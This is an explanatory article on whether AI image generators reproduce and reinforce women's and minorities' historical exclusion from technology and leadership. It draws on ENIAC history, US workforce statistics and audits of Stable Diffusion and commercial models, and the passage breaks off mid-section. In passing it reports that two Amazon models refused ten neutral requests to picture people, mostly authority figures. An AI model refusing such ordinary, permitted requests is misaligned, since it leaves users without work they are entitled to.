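# Whether AI-generated images mirror the historical exclusion of women and minorities from technology and leadership, and whether they reinforce it

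## What would it mean for AI pictures to mirror and reinforce exclusion?

An image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written request. When the request leaves gender and race open, as in "a photo of an engineer" or "a photo of a chief executive", many generators mostly draw men, and often white men. One view is that they do this because they learned from pictures shaped by the long exclusion of women and minorities from technology and leadership, and that their output now helps to keep that exclusion going.

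The Gender Equity Policy Institute's October report, *How AI Fails Women* (2026), states the claim in its broadest form, that "AI systems learn from an unequal past". The institute argues that these systems absorb stereotypes, make them seem objective and amplify them through feedback, because "biased output becomes part of the data on which the next model trains". The report covers AI in general, across six domains that include lending, medicine and criminal sentencing, and pictures are a small part of its case. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, makes a similar argument. According to UN News (2026), the agency regards gendered answers from AI as the "predictable output" of training on decades of unequal representation, and its digital lead, Jayathma Wickramanayake, described a written record in which "women were filed under home and family". Because she was speaking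 of text, and both organisations argue mainly about women, the claim needs separate evidence for pictures and for race.

### Four links in the claim

The claim is a chain, and each link could turn out true or false on its own.

The claim that AI pictures mirror exclusion assumes that exclusion shaped the pictures used to train the models. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses the term historical bias for cases where the data describe the world accurately but the world itself is the problem. In its example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so a perfectly representative sample of those chief executives' portraits would have been 5% women. The paper distinguishes this from representation bias, where the sample has too few examples of some group for a model to learn from. Web pictures could have either bias. They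 could also show a larger share of women than the profession has, if magazines and stock-photo agencies prefer to picture the exceptions.

The next claim is that the pictures in the archive shaped the model. A generator has little but its training to go on, but developers make many choices after they have collected the pictures, such as which ones to filter out, how to encode requests, and how to tune the finished system. A skew, meaning an uneven share of a group among the pictures produced for a role, might come more from these choices than from the archive.

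AI pictures reinforce exclusion only if they change viewers' beliefs about who does a job or influence whom viewers pick for it, and they might do neither.

The remaining link is the institute's feedback loop, in which generated images become training data. This happens if someone posts generated pictures online and a developer later collects them, even if the pictures don't change any viewer's mind. Suresh and Guttag describe a longer loop, which could run independently of the first. In it, decisions made under a model's influence change the world, and the next dataset reflects that changed world.

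Mirroring concerns where a skew in the pictures came from, and reinforcing concerns its later effects, so each needs its own evidence. An audit generates many pictures from fixed prompts and counts who appears in them, which establishes only that a skew exists.

### How a generator fills in what the prompt leaves out

Developers train an image generator on pictures paired with captions, usually the text that accompanied each picture on the web. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) examines two early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator. Its training data came from the 2.3 billion English-language pairs in LAION, a family of public datasets.

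Stable Diffusion and many other generators rely on diffusion, a method that learns to take noise out of pictures. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, give a compact account of it. During training, software compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in random noise:

noisy picture = a × picture + s × noise

The weight a falls and s rises as the noise increases. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise. Over many pictures, the network learns which visual features tend to go with which words. The objective has no term for balance, so if most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, an estimate that favours a man's face will usually have the smaller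 error.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that run this process in reverse to generate a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. In many systems this is CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. The image network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the encoded prompt (Yamamoto and colleagues used 28 steps). A decoder then expands the result into a full-size picture. Each component learned from data, so each can add its own skew. For instance, an encoder that associates "doctor" with men skews the picture toward men before the image network starts.

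An image usually has to show visible details that a text prompt can leave open, such as a person's gender. When Yamamoto and colleagues used the prompt "capital letter a", with no colour given, the generator made the letter dark green. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) call such outcomes implicit decisions in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*. Given "a photo of a person", the model has to depict someone of some gender, age and race. The result depends on patterns in its training data and the random noise it starts from, so different noise can give a different person.

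Zaleska and colleagues also looked for where in the network this happens. They generated pictures from unspecific prompts, had a classifier label the people in them, and tested how well a simple statistical probe could predict the label from the activity in each layer. The probes did better after the layers in which parts of the picture exchange information than after the layers through which the prompt enters. When the researchers slightly changed the activity in two to four of the best-predicting layers, the mix of genders in the pictures changed, which suggests that these layers help determine gender and don't just reflect a choice made elsewhere. To study when details are settled, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal activity partway through. Details named in the prompt were about equally readable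 throughout, while unnamed ones tended to become clearer in later steps. Scene layout and lighting were readable early, while clothing and hair, which viewers use to judge gender, became readable later.

Researchers call a prompt neutral if it names a role but no gender or race. The kind of person the generator then draws is its default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of the generator Qwen-Image, measures the default rate, which is the share of pictures from neutral prompts that show the stereotyped attribute. It separately measures how often the generator complies when the prompt names an attribute. Measuring both is useful because a generator may draw a woman engineer on request but almost never do so unasked. Defaults also differ between products. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, found that for "a person" and similar wordings, one of Google's generators tended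 to show women and one of OpenAI's tended to show men.

A generator's default can differ from the proportions in its training data. Suppose a quarter of the engineers in the training pictures are women. A generator that had learned the proportions exactly would draw a woman about one time in four, but one that always drew engineers as the more common gender would never draw a woman.

Commercial products can add another stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses reasoning and web search to develop a basic prompt into a worked-out image. This stage could add a gender or race in words before the image is generated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the model that followed in September 2026, lists templates and shared prompts among the new features, so some of the wording may not be the user's own. Outsiders can see little of this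 process. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion or some other method, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) noted.

### Three yardsticks for a skew

Whether an image generator's output is skewed depends on what it is compared with. Let G be the percentage of women among the people in a generator's pictures of a job, W the percentage among people who hold that job, and T the percentage among people in the training pictures of that job.

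Comparing images with an even split means measuring how far G lies from 50. Smith and colleagues call this target "demographic parity". It is simple for two genders but less so for race, because the target share depends on how many categories the researcher recognises. With the four that Zaleska and colleagues used (white, Black, Asian and Indian), an even split would be 25% each.

The workforce comparison asks whether the pictures match the profession. The workforce gap is

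G − W

and a negative value means that the generator draws fewer women than the job employs. For a job that women dominate, such as nursing, the stereotype would show up as a positive gap, so the sign means nothing until one knows the job.

The comparison with the training data asks whether the generator made an existing imbalance worse. Seshadri and colleagues, who adapted the measure from earlier work, compute amplification as

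|G − 50| − |T − 50|

which is the output's distance from an even split minus the training pictures' distance from it. Zero means that the generator passed the imbalance on unchanged.

In an invented case, women make up 5% of the engineers a generator draws, 16% of working engineers and 25% of the engineers in the training pictures. The top row of the table shows the result. The other rows change only the share of women in the output, with the workforce share (W) and training share (T) held fixed.

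| Women in the output (G) | Distance from an even split | Workforce gap (W = 16) | Amplification (T = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 points | −11 points | +20 points |
| 16% | 34 points | 0 | +9 points |
| 25% | 25 points | +9 points | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | +34 points | −25 points |

No output passes all three tests. If women appear in 16% of the generated pictures, the pictures match the profession, but the generator has amplified the imbalance in its training pictures. At 25%, it matches its training pictures but shows a larger share of women than the profession has. The original 5% fails every test, for different reasons. Of its 45-point distance from an even split, 25 points were already in the training pictures and the generator added the other 20. The training pictures had a larger share of women than the profession, but a critic who saw only the workforce gap of −11 points might conclude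 that they had too few.

Seshadri and colleagues point out that comparing generated pictures with training data answers a different question from comparing them with real-world statistics. Mirroring depends on T, because only the training pictures can show whether the model inherited a skew or added to it. W bears on whether a viewer gets an accurate impression of the profession today. The figure of 50 is an ideal that people may reasonably reject. Someone who thinks a picture should inform will object to a generator that draws women as half of all engineers when they are 16%. The concept of historical bias offers a reply, which is that an accurate picture of an unjust situation can still do harm. Suresh and Guttag ask whether image search results for "CEO" should reflect the 2018 figure of 5% women, and they leave the judgement to the people affected and other stakeholders. Google had by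 then changed its results to show more women.

The formulas also have weaknesses. Because amplification uses absolute distances, a generator that turned 25% women into 75% would score zero; Seshadri and colleagues exclude occupations where the skew changes direction. W varies with the country, the year and the exact job title. T depends on which pictures count as pictures of an engineer, and captions often say "female engineer" where a neutral prompt says only "engineer". For most commercial products, nobody outside the company can calculate T. The word "amplification" is also used loosely. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a comparison with the workforce, which readers could mistake for a comparison with the training data.

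The three yardsticks also don't define how large a gap is too large. Smith and colleagues complain that most research names an ideal and measures the distance to it without setting a threshold for whether a system passes or fails.

### Gender and race in people who do not exist

All these percentages are based on perceived gender and perceived race, meaning what a viewer or a classifier infers from the picture. The people in generated images don't exist, so researchers can't ask them how they identify. Girrbach and colleagues consider this kind of labelling more acceptable than labelling real people in photographs, since no actual person can be mislabelled.

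Gender cannot be read from every picture. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) codes it as female, male, neutral (for someone who could pass as either or neither) or no information, as when the face is hidden. Automated studies usually keep only the clear cases. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to compare each face with the phrases "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and dropped any picture where the classifier was less than 90% confident. Girrbach and colleagues first cut each person out of the scene so that the background, such as a workshop or a kitchen, could not affect the classification. They also discarded pictures with no people, no readable gender or both men and women, which reduced the set from about 3.2 million pictures to 2.3 million. G is therefore a share of the pictures that remain, and it leaves out non-binary people almost entirely.

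This is somewhat circular, because CLIP also encodes the prompts for Stable Diffusion, so the generator and the tool used to measure it may share the same associations. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP has its own biases, and they checked its labels against human judgements.

Race is harder than gender to identify in an image. Some studies assign people to a handful of racial categories. Others measure skin tone, which is not the same as race, and warm lighting can change the measurement. Balestri corrected for the colour of the light before measuring skin tone.

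### Misrepresentation and lost opportunities

"Harm" can mean two things here. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes allocational harm as unfairly depriving people of opportunities or resources, typically in employment, finance or housing, because of the group they belong to. Representational harm affects beliefs and attitudes about a group, and therefore its standing in society. The paper's example is an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. *Back to the Communities* (2025) adopts a list of five harms that also includes worse service for some groups, damage to relations between people, and effects on society at large.

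An image generator does not hire anyone or approve loans, so misrepresentation is the more direct charge against it. People disagree about whether that charge is serious by itself. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often leading to allocational ones, meaning unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, but also as damaging in their own right, since stereotypes can serve to justify oppression. Suresh and Guttag illustrate both points with a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often for African American names. The advertisements could lead a lender to deny people loans, and they spread a stereotype even if no lender discriminates.

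Similarly, an engineering recruitment brochure full of AI-generated men misrepresents the profession as soon as it appears. Such pictures keep a woman out of a job only if they contribute to her decision not to apply or an employer's decision to reject her. Showing this requires evidence of how pictures affect behaviour, not evidence from other kinds of AI. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's example of a lender whose pricing model overcharged women shows an allocational harm, but it didn't involve pictures.

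## How were women and minorities kept out of technology and leadership, and what did the pictures record?

Women did much of the calculating and early programming behind America's first electronic computer, and their employers classed both as clerical work. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) describes how engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built that machine, ENIAC, for the US Army during the Second World War to calculate the paths of shells. Until about 1945, a "computer" was a person. Men had done ballistics calculations in the First World War, but in the Second the army was taking almost every able-bodied man, and nearly two hundred young women did them for the ENIAC project. Most human computers were college graduates. According to a 1942 memorandum from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, engineers thought such repetitive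 work wasted their own education and admitted that the women did it faster and more accurately.

In July 1945 six of these women (Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff) began learning to program ENIAC. Their job title was "operator", and their superiors regarded building the hardware as men's work and programming it as a secondary task that suited women. Programming turned out to be much harder than their superiors had assumed. The six used wiring diagrams to work out how ENIAC operated, and crawled inside it to find burnt-out vacuum tubes. By Jennings's account, they could diagnose a fault as well as the engineers could, almost down to the individual tube.

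Formal rules kept women from advancing. Newspapers listed men's and women's jobs separately. In 1942 the War Department classified every military specialty as suitable or unsuitable for women, and any job that involved supervising men was automatically unsuitable. The law that gave the Women's Army Corps full military status barred its commander from rising above colonel. Corps officers could command men only if a superior specifically ordered it.

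After the war, women also lost many of the technical jobs. Light reports that by 1946 men returning from military service had filled most of the open computing jobs at the National Bureau of Standards. But some women stayed in the field. Snyder, later Betty Holberton, programmed the UNIVAC computer and worked on the programming language COBOL. Most of the programmers on the Institute for Advanced Study's computer project in Princeton were women until about 1951.

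### Did programming change from women's work to men's?

Historians disagree about what happened next. In the best-known account, employers originally thought of programming as women's work, and it became masculine over the late 1950s and 1960s, partly because of how they chose recruits. Nathan Ensmenger summarises this account in *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014) and presents it at length in the book *The Computer Boys Take Over*.

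Employers were short of programmers and did not know what made a good one. In 1956 IBM ran advertisements aimed at people who liked music or chess, and the first attracted only two applicants new to programming, according to a review of the book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013). In the 1960s IBM and the System Development Corporation used aptitude tests and psychological profiles instead. The tests often stressed mathematics, although there was little evidence that much data processing work required it.

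According to Stanford University's account of Ensmenger's research, the mathematical puzzles may have favoured men because they were more likely to have taken mathematics at school. The answers also leaked, and men could study them through college fraternities and Elks lodges, which did not admit women. Personality profiles, which looked for an ideal type of programmer, favoured men even more. These tools could favour men without mentioning gender. Bias was more open elsewhere in the industry. Computer advertisements increasingly associated women staff with error and inefficiency, and in 1961 a comedy piece in the trade magazine *Datamation* listed "women programmers who don't wear lipstick" among things that were out of fashion.

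Ensmenger's *Making Programming Masculine* opens with "The Computer Girls", a 1967 *Cosmopolitan* article that gives some idea of how many women programmers there were to displace. Its author, Lois Mandel, counted more than 20,000 in the United States and reported immediate demand for 20,000 more. Without the number of men, her count doesn't show what share of programmers were women.

Thomas Misa, also a historian of computing, assembled 50,000 records for *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* because US government statistics on computing begin only around 1970. The records came from the membership lists of a professional society, conference attendance and six computer user groups. *Women's Participation in Computing* (Misa, 2024) reports that women's share of attendees at SHARE, one of the user groups, rose between 1955 and 1973 to roughly 12%. Women were more than 25% of SHARE's managers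 and officers by the late 1980s. In *Gender Bias in Computing* (2022), Misa concludes that the data contradict the idea that programming became masculine in the 1960s, and that writers have often overestimated women's early share. Misa thinks today's bias dates from the 1980s and after.

The two accounts are partly about different people. Employers probably sent staff they thought worth the travel to user-group meetings, so many women in junior posts may not have attended. Haigh writes in *Masculinity and the Machine Man* that corporate computing departments were full of women from the beginning, but that men and women clustered in different occupations. A department could therefore employ many women and still send mostly men to SHARE. Even so, Misa's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that women once dominated the profession, and the ENIAC six cannot be taken to represent all early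 programmers.

There is less dispute that women's share of computing jobs later declined, after peaking around the late 1980s. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (Misa, 2025) counted paper authors at the leading conference in academic software engineering from 1976 to 2010 and found a dozen years in which women's exclusion was statistically significant. Most photographs on the web are probably from after the late-1980s peak, so an image generator trained on them would have learned mainly from the period of decline, whatever the 1950s were like.

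Mar Hicks's *Programmed Inequality: How Britain Discarded Women Technologists and Lost Its Edge in Computing* describes how women in the British civil service operated office machines and early computers before managers gave the work to men. Hicks argues that this exclusion harmed Britain's computing industry as well as the women.

### Race, and who holds the jobs now

Racial exclusion was sometimes open segregation. At NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, Black women who worked as computers had a separate unit until 1958. In other cases, an industry employed many people from a minority, but only in production. Lisa Nakamura's *Indigenous Circuits* (2014) is about Navajo women in early electronics manufacture. So a group missing from pictures of engineers may still have worked in the industry.

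The latest official figures show a similar division. They are US averages for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The bureau has no single entry for engineers, so the combined row below is an employment-weighted average of the nine engineering categories large enough to have published percentages.

| US workers, 2025 | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic or Latino |
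|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 47.1% | 75.7% | 12.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Chief executives | 33.0% | 85.3% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Computer programmers | 18.5% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 20.9% | 9.2% |
| Software developers | 20.3% | 51.9% | 5.4% | 39.8% | 6.1% |
| Engineers, nine categories combined | 17% | 75% | 6% | 17% | 11% |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 10.1% | 72.5% | 3.6% | 20.6% | 10.6% |
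| Electrical and electronics assemblers | 48.8% | 65.4% | 10.0% | 21.8% | 24.4% |

Hispanic or Latino people can be of any race, so the last column overlaps with the others. The averages omit October, when a government shutdown prevented the survey.

Women are nearly half of the people who assemble electronic equipment and a tenth of the engineers in the field. Black workers' share falls from 10.0% to 3.6% between the same two jobs, and Hispanic workers' share from 24.4% to 10.6%. Asian workers, by contrast, are about a fifth of both groups and nearly 40% of software developers, more than five times their share of the workforce. White people are a smaller share of software developers than of all workers. A generator that drew every developer as a white man would therefore misstate the profession's racial make-up mainly by leaving out Asian developers. If it drew every chief executive that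 way, it would be much closer to the official figure on race, because 85.3% of chief executives are white.

The clustering that Haigh described also persists within computing. Women make up 8.0% of computer network architects but 44.0% of systems analysts. Black workers make up 15.0% of systems analysts, above their share of all workers. Because these shares vary so much by job, there is no single correct way to picture people who work with computers.

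Women's share of leadership depends just as much on how leadership is defined. The bureau counts 1.8 million chief executives, a third of them women, whereas Suresh and Guttag cited a figure of 5% for the Fortune 500 in 2018. Few of those 1.8 million people can be heads of famous companies, but press photographs of chief executives mostly show people who are. A web search for pictures of a chief executive may therefore return a share of women closer to that of the Fortune 500 than to the official figure.

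Low shares alone do not prove exclusion, because they could also reflect what people choose to study or apply for. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, examined the high-tech workforce from 2014 to 2022. TechTarget reported that women were still less than a quarter of high-tech workers, a share that had hardly changed since 2005, and that Black and Hispanic workers were also under-represented. The commission did not explain these gaps in its report. The evidence of barriers comes from the historical cases, whose rules and tests survive in documents. It is stronger for the mid-twentieth century than for the present, and more detailed for women than for racial minorities.

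### How the women of ENIAC dropped out of its pictures

Employment statistics include people who are never photographed. A person appears in a picture archive only if their picture is taken, published and kept. ENIAC is an unusually well-documented example of how this process can leave out a group.

The army presented the machine to the public in February 1946. Snyder and Jennings had developed the program for the main demonstration, a trajectory calculation. Light found that the War Department's press releases named three men as primarily responsible for the technical work and left out the women operators, so reporters did not interview them. *The New York Times* reported that the job would have kept "100 trained men" busy for a year, although the army's laboratory and the Moore School hired almost exclusively women as computers.

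One photograph with the article shows a man in uniform in the foreground, plugging in wires. Two women are in the background, but they are hard to spot. The photograph became one of the most widely reproduced pictures of ENIAC. That October, the army used it in a recruitment advertisement in *Popular Science Monthly* with the women cropped out. Light allows that there was some reason for this, since the operators were civilians and the army was recruiting soldiers.

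Photographers took other pictures of the women, but almost none reached the public. Captain Herman Goldstine, the army's liaison with the project, judged many in one set too poor to publish. Horace Woodward, who was writing about ENIAC for the journal *Science*, took another set that he said had turned out nicely. He had not meant to publish them, and his article neither showed nor mentioned the women.

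The captions are as relevant to image generators as the faces, because generators train on both. The *Times* caption referred to "attendants preparing the machine". In the captions Goldstine sent with the unpublished set, Bilas, Jennings and Lichterman are "ENIAC operators" who set switches or stand at function tables, and the two men beside them are "maintenance engineers". A model trained on these photographs and captions would associate "engineer" with the men, but it would not associate women with programming, even though the pictures showed women programming. Light adds that later histories tended to print photographs of the women without their names.

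The 1946 case is useful because other published pictures of work result from the same choices about whom to photograph, which picture to print and what to call the people in it. The few photographs themselves make no difference to a dataset of billions of images. Light connects the case to the historian Margaret Rossiter's "Matilda effect", in which people at the top of a profession receive repeated publicity and enter the historical record, while their subordinates quickly drop out of it.

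Publicity can also overstate women's place in technical work. During the war the government filled pamphlets and the press with stories of women in technical jobs, which Light considers far rosier than the jobs themselves. A 1956 bulletin from the Department of Labor's Women's Bureau had several pictures of women working with computers. Manufacturers regularly used women to demonstrate typewriters and IBM office products, which put women in the picture without suggesting that they had designed anything. An archive could therefore contain too few women or too many compared with the workforce, depending on who wanted to publicise what, and finding out which requires a count.

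### A count of search results

The largest such count is *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024). Earlier audits of Google's image search had typically covered 50 occupations or fewer and a few thousand pictures. For this one, the researchers used 3,495 social categories, from occupations such as "doctor" to general roles such as "neighbour", taken from WordNet, a database of English words. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each category, using new accounts so that browsing history could not affect the results. Further searches and more than half a million pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb brought the total to over a million.

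The researchers hired 6,392 people to label the faces from Google as female, male or non-binary. Three people judged each face, and the researchers used the majority label. All three agreed on 91% of the images. They excluded the 2% of judgements that were non-binary from the analysis. These labels measure perceived gender, but the results also held for the IMDb and Wikipedia pictures, which show celebrities whose own gender identity is on record.

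Each category received a score from −1 to 1:

score = share of men − share of women

Each category is scored from −1, when its pictures show only women, to 1, when they show only men, with 0 for an even split. Across the 2,986 categories that the researchers could also score in news text, Google Images averaged 0.14, equivalent to 57% men and 43% women. Men were the majority in 62% of these categories.

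For 685 occupations, the researchers could compare the pictures with official US figures for 2019. Women were 46% of the workers in an average occupation (a score of 0.08) and 42.5% of the people pictured (0.15). The pictures therefore under-represented women by about 3.5 percentage points, which is too little to account for most of the gap between Google Images and the Fortune 500. The average gives rare and common occupations equal weight, and occupations whose pictures show too many women offset those that show too few. The difference for a particular job, such as engineer, could be much larger, or smaller.

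Search results are also a selection from the web, because Google decides which hundred pictures come first. The researchers found that the skew persisted when they accounted for ranking and when they collected more pictures per category. It also appeared in searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt, Singapore and Toronto, as well as New York, where they ran the main searches. But their data cannot show how much of the skew comes from the choices of photographers and publishers and how much from Google's. The scores also do not cover race, so they cannot show whether executives in pictures are more often white than actual executives.

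To compare the pictures with text, the researchers took a language model trained on Google News articles and measured how closely it associated each category with words for men or for women. They rescaled the results so that the category most associated with women scored −1 and the one most associated with men scored 1. The average score was 0.03 for text and 0.14 for pictures. The text score measures association between words rather than counting people, so 0.03 does not mean 51.5% men. Part of the difference could come from the rescaling, although the result held under other rescaling methods and for several other language models.

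Gender associations were also stronger in pictures than in text, for both female-leaning and male-leaning categories. Guilbeault and colleagues' explanation is that a sentence such as "The doctor administered the test" leaves the doctor's gender open, while a photograph of the doctor usually shows it. For the 685 occupations, the news text was neutral on average, with a score of 0, which made it less male than the workforce. On these measures the pictures were more male than both the news and the workforce, so UN Women's criticism of the written record, whether or not it holds for text, understates the problem for pictures.

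## Whom do image generators draw as engineers, programmers and executives, and does it match the workforce?

For the average occupation, the share of women in web pictures is about 3.5 percentage points lower than in the US workforce. In AI-generated pictures, the gap is often several times as large. In most audits, men make up a far larger share of generated engineers and programmers than of real ones. Audit results vary much more for executives and for jobs held mostly by women.

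The first audits, from 2022 and 2023, examined DALL·E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), Luccioni and colleagues tested 150 occupations and found that the images showed mostly men and mostly white people. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) summarises two other audits. In one, Sun and colleagues made more than 15,000 pictures with DALL·E 2, which showed too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. In the other, Gorska and Jemielniak collected 99 pictures of professionals from nine generators, and 76% showed men.

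### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models are fairer. They chose ten jobs historically dominated by men and ten historically dominated by women, and wrote five neutral prompts for each job, such as "a headshot of a programmer". They made 20 pictures per prompt with each of four Stable Diffusion releases (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium), 8,000 in all. DeepFace, a program that estimates gender and race from faces, labelled the person in each picture as a man or a woman.

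Men made up 76.4% of the pictures. Depending on the release, they were 97–100% of programmers, 96–97% of engineers and 82–99% of scientists. In the 2023 US workforce figures that Gupta and Brown used, men were 78% of programmers, 84% of engineers and 52% of scientists. Averaged over all 20 jobs, women's share of the pictures was 20–31 points below their share of the workforce. Gupta and Brown call this gap "amplification", but they have no data on the training pictures.

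The scientist result has the largest gap of the three and the weakest reference figure. The 48% covers the life, physical and social sciences together, but Gupta and Brown give women's share as about 20% in physics, 50% in biology and 75% in psychology. A generator that draws 18% women is close to accurate if "scientist" in practice means a physicist, but one that draws 1% is far below women's share in any of these fields.

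The table shows the results by release. The two columns for groups of jobs follow from the paper's averages and are rounded.

| Release | Men, all 20 jobs | Men, ten historically male jobs | Men, ten historically female jobs | Average distance from an even split | Average workforce gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 94% | 60% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 96% | 59% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
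| XL | 81.0% | 97% | 65% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 95% | 45% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

The skew grew worse up to XL and then eased, but only in jobs that women have historically held. Programmers were 100% male in both release 1.5 and 3 Medium. Compared with 1.5, 3 Medium is closer to the actual workforce but no closer to an even split, because it draws women as the majority in more of the jobs where they are the majority of workers.

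Gupta and Brown's own results include exceptions to their conclusion that the models always depict jobs as more male than the workforce. Women made up 12–20% of the pilots drawn by the three earlier releases, compared with 9% of actual US pilots.

### Thirteen commercial models

Many people use commercial products instead of Stable Diffusion, which is free to download. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI and four other companies in July and August 2025. Contreras works for Aymara, which sells evaluation tools, including the one used in the study, so the paper's conclusion that the industry needs standardised automated testing also benefits the company.

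Aymara's software generated 75 neutral prompts, 25 each for jobs that are stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neither. Each model made one picture per prompt, except that two Amazon models refused a total of ten requests, mostly for authority figures, which left 965 pictures. An AI judge classified each picture by whether it showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 pictures. When a face was obscured, the AI judge guessed less often than the human did. Anyone it didn't identify as a man was counted as not a man, so the male shares may be slightly too low.

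| Type of job | Men in the pictures | Men in the US workforce | Men in the global workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Neither | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

Men made up a larger share of the pictures than of the workforce in every row, and the gap was largest in jobs with no strong stereotype. Contreras writes that the generators under-represented men in jobs stereotyped as female, but the averages show men slightly over-represented there, by a margin small enough to be chance. The workforce figures are rough, because Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median. Using global figures instead of American ones makes every gap about three points smaller but does not change the pattern.

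The models differed widely. Men were 73.3% of the people drawn by Recraft V3 and 46.7% of those drawn by Runway's Gen-4. Gen-4 had the widest split of any model, drawing men in 96% of the male-typed jobs and 4% of the female-typed ones, even though its overall share was close to half. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew 48.6% men overall and was much closer to balance within each group, at 64% and 37.5%. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 drew men in 96% of male-typed jobs, 16% of female-typed jobs and 88% of jobs with no strong stereotype. Each share for a job group comes from about 25 pictures, so differences of 10 or even 20 points between two models may mean little.

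Contreras takes the variation as evidence that a strong skew results from design choices and is not inevitable. The results show that a commercial model can avoid such a skew, but not how Amazon managed it. The company could have used different training pictures, rewritten the prompts or done something else.

### Technology and leadership roles

Contreras gives no figures for individual jobs, and the male-typed group mixes manual work with senior posts. For specific roles, the best study to read alongside Gupta and Brown is *GLEaN*, by Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026). They used Stable Diffusion XL to generate more than 1,000 pictures for each of 40 prompts, kept those in which the person faced the camera, and blended them into one composite portrait per prompt. They also used CLIP to label the individual pictures by gender.

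The table compares both studies with the 2025 US figures, matching software engineers to software developers and business executives to chief executives.

| Role and generator | Women in the pictures | Women in the job | Workforce gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, four Stable Diffusion releases (Gupta and Brown) | 0–3% | 18.5% | −15.5 to −18.5 points |
| Programmer, GPT Image 1 (Gupta and Brown, 20 pictures) | 20% | 18.5% | +1.5 points |
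| Engineer, four Stable Diffusion releases (Gupta and Brown) | 3–4% | 17% | −13 to −14 points |
| Software engineer, Stable Diffusion XL (Ding and colleagues) | 10.2% | 20.3% | −10.1 points |
| Business executive, Stable Diffusion XL (Ding and colleagues) | 28.5% | 33.0% | −4.5 points |

Women's share of the programmers and engineers in Stable Diffusion's images is half their share of the real workforce or less. GPT Image 1 matched the profession's share of women in a pilot test, but the test was so small that the model's true figure could be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

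Women made up a surprisingly high 28.5% of the business executives drawn by Stable Diffusion XL, not far below their share of all US chief executives and far above their 5% share of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. They were also 25.6% of the judges in the same study, but only 11.6% of the people drawn for "a leader", 3.6% of politicians and 3.3% of bankers. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a smaller test of 12 occupations with ten pictures per model, found that chief executives, presidents and developers were all predominantly male.

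Compared with Germany's workforce, however, four of the five models tested in *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) drew technical work as less male than it is. The exception was Playground v2.5. The study compared 21,140 generated pictures of 151 occupations, made from German and English prompts, with German employment statistics for 2024. Women were 26% of the people pictured in technical and engineering jobs when the prompt was in English and 34% when it was in German.

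That result deserves some caution because the German job categories matched the 151 occupations only loosely, and the German prompts included explicitly feminine titles such as "Buchhalterin", a woman accountant. If the comparison counted those pictures, it overstated how often the models draw women without being asked to. But the English figure of 26% is also well above anything Gupta and Brown found for engineers or programmers. Both findings may be correct, since the category is broader than those two jobs and the prompts asked for "a photo of the face" of each worker.

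When a generator is used around the world, whether its images match the workforce depends on the country chosen for comparison. A generator has one default for "engineer", or at most one per language, while women's share of engineers varies by country, so the same images can under-represent women in one place and over-represent them in another. Stable Diffusion's images of programmers, however, show almost no women, which would be inaccurate in any country where women do a noticeable share of the programming.

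### The dispute over male nurses and hair stylists

Gupta and Brown's most unusual finding is that men were 57.6% of the people pictured in jobs that women have historically held. Men were 52–70% of the hair stylists pictured, depending on the release, although 92% of US hair stylists are women. In the three earlier releases, men were also 76–83% of teachers and 71–80% of social workers.

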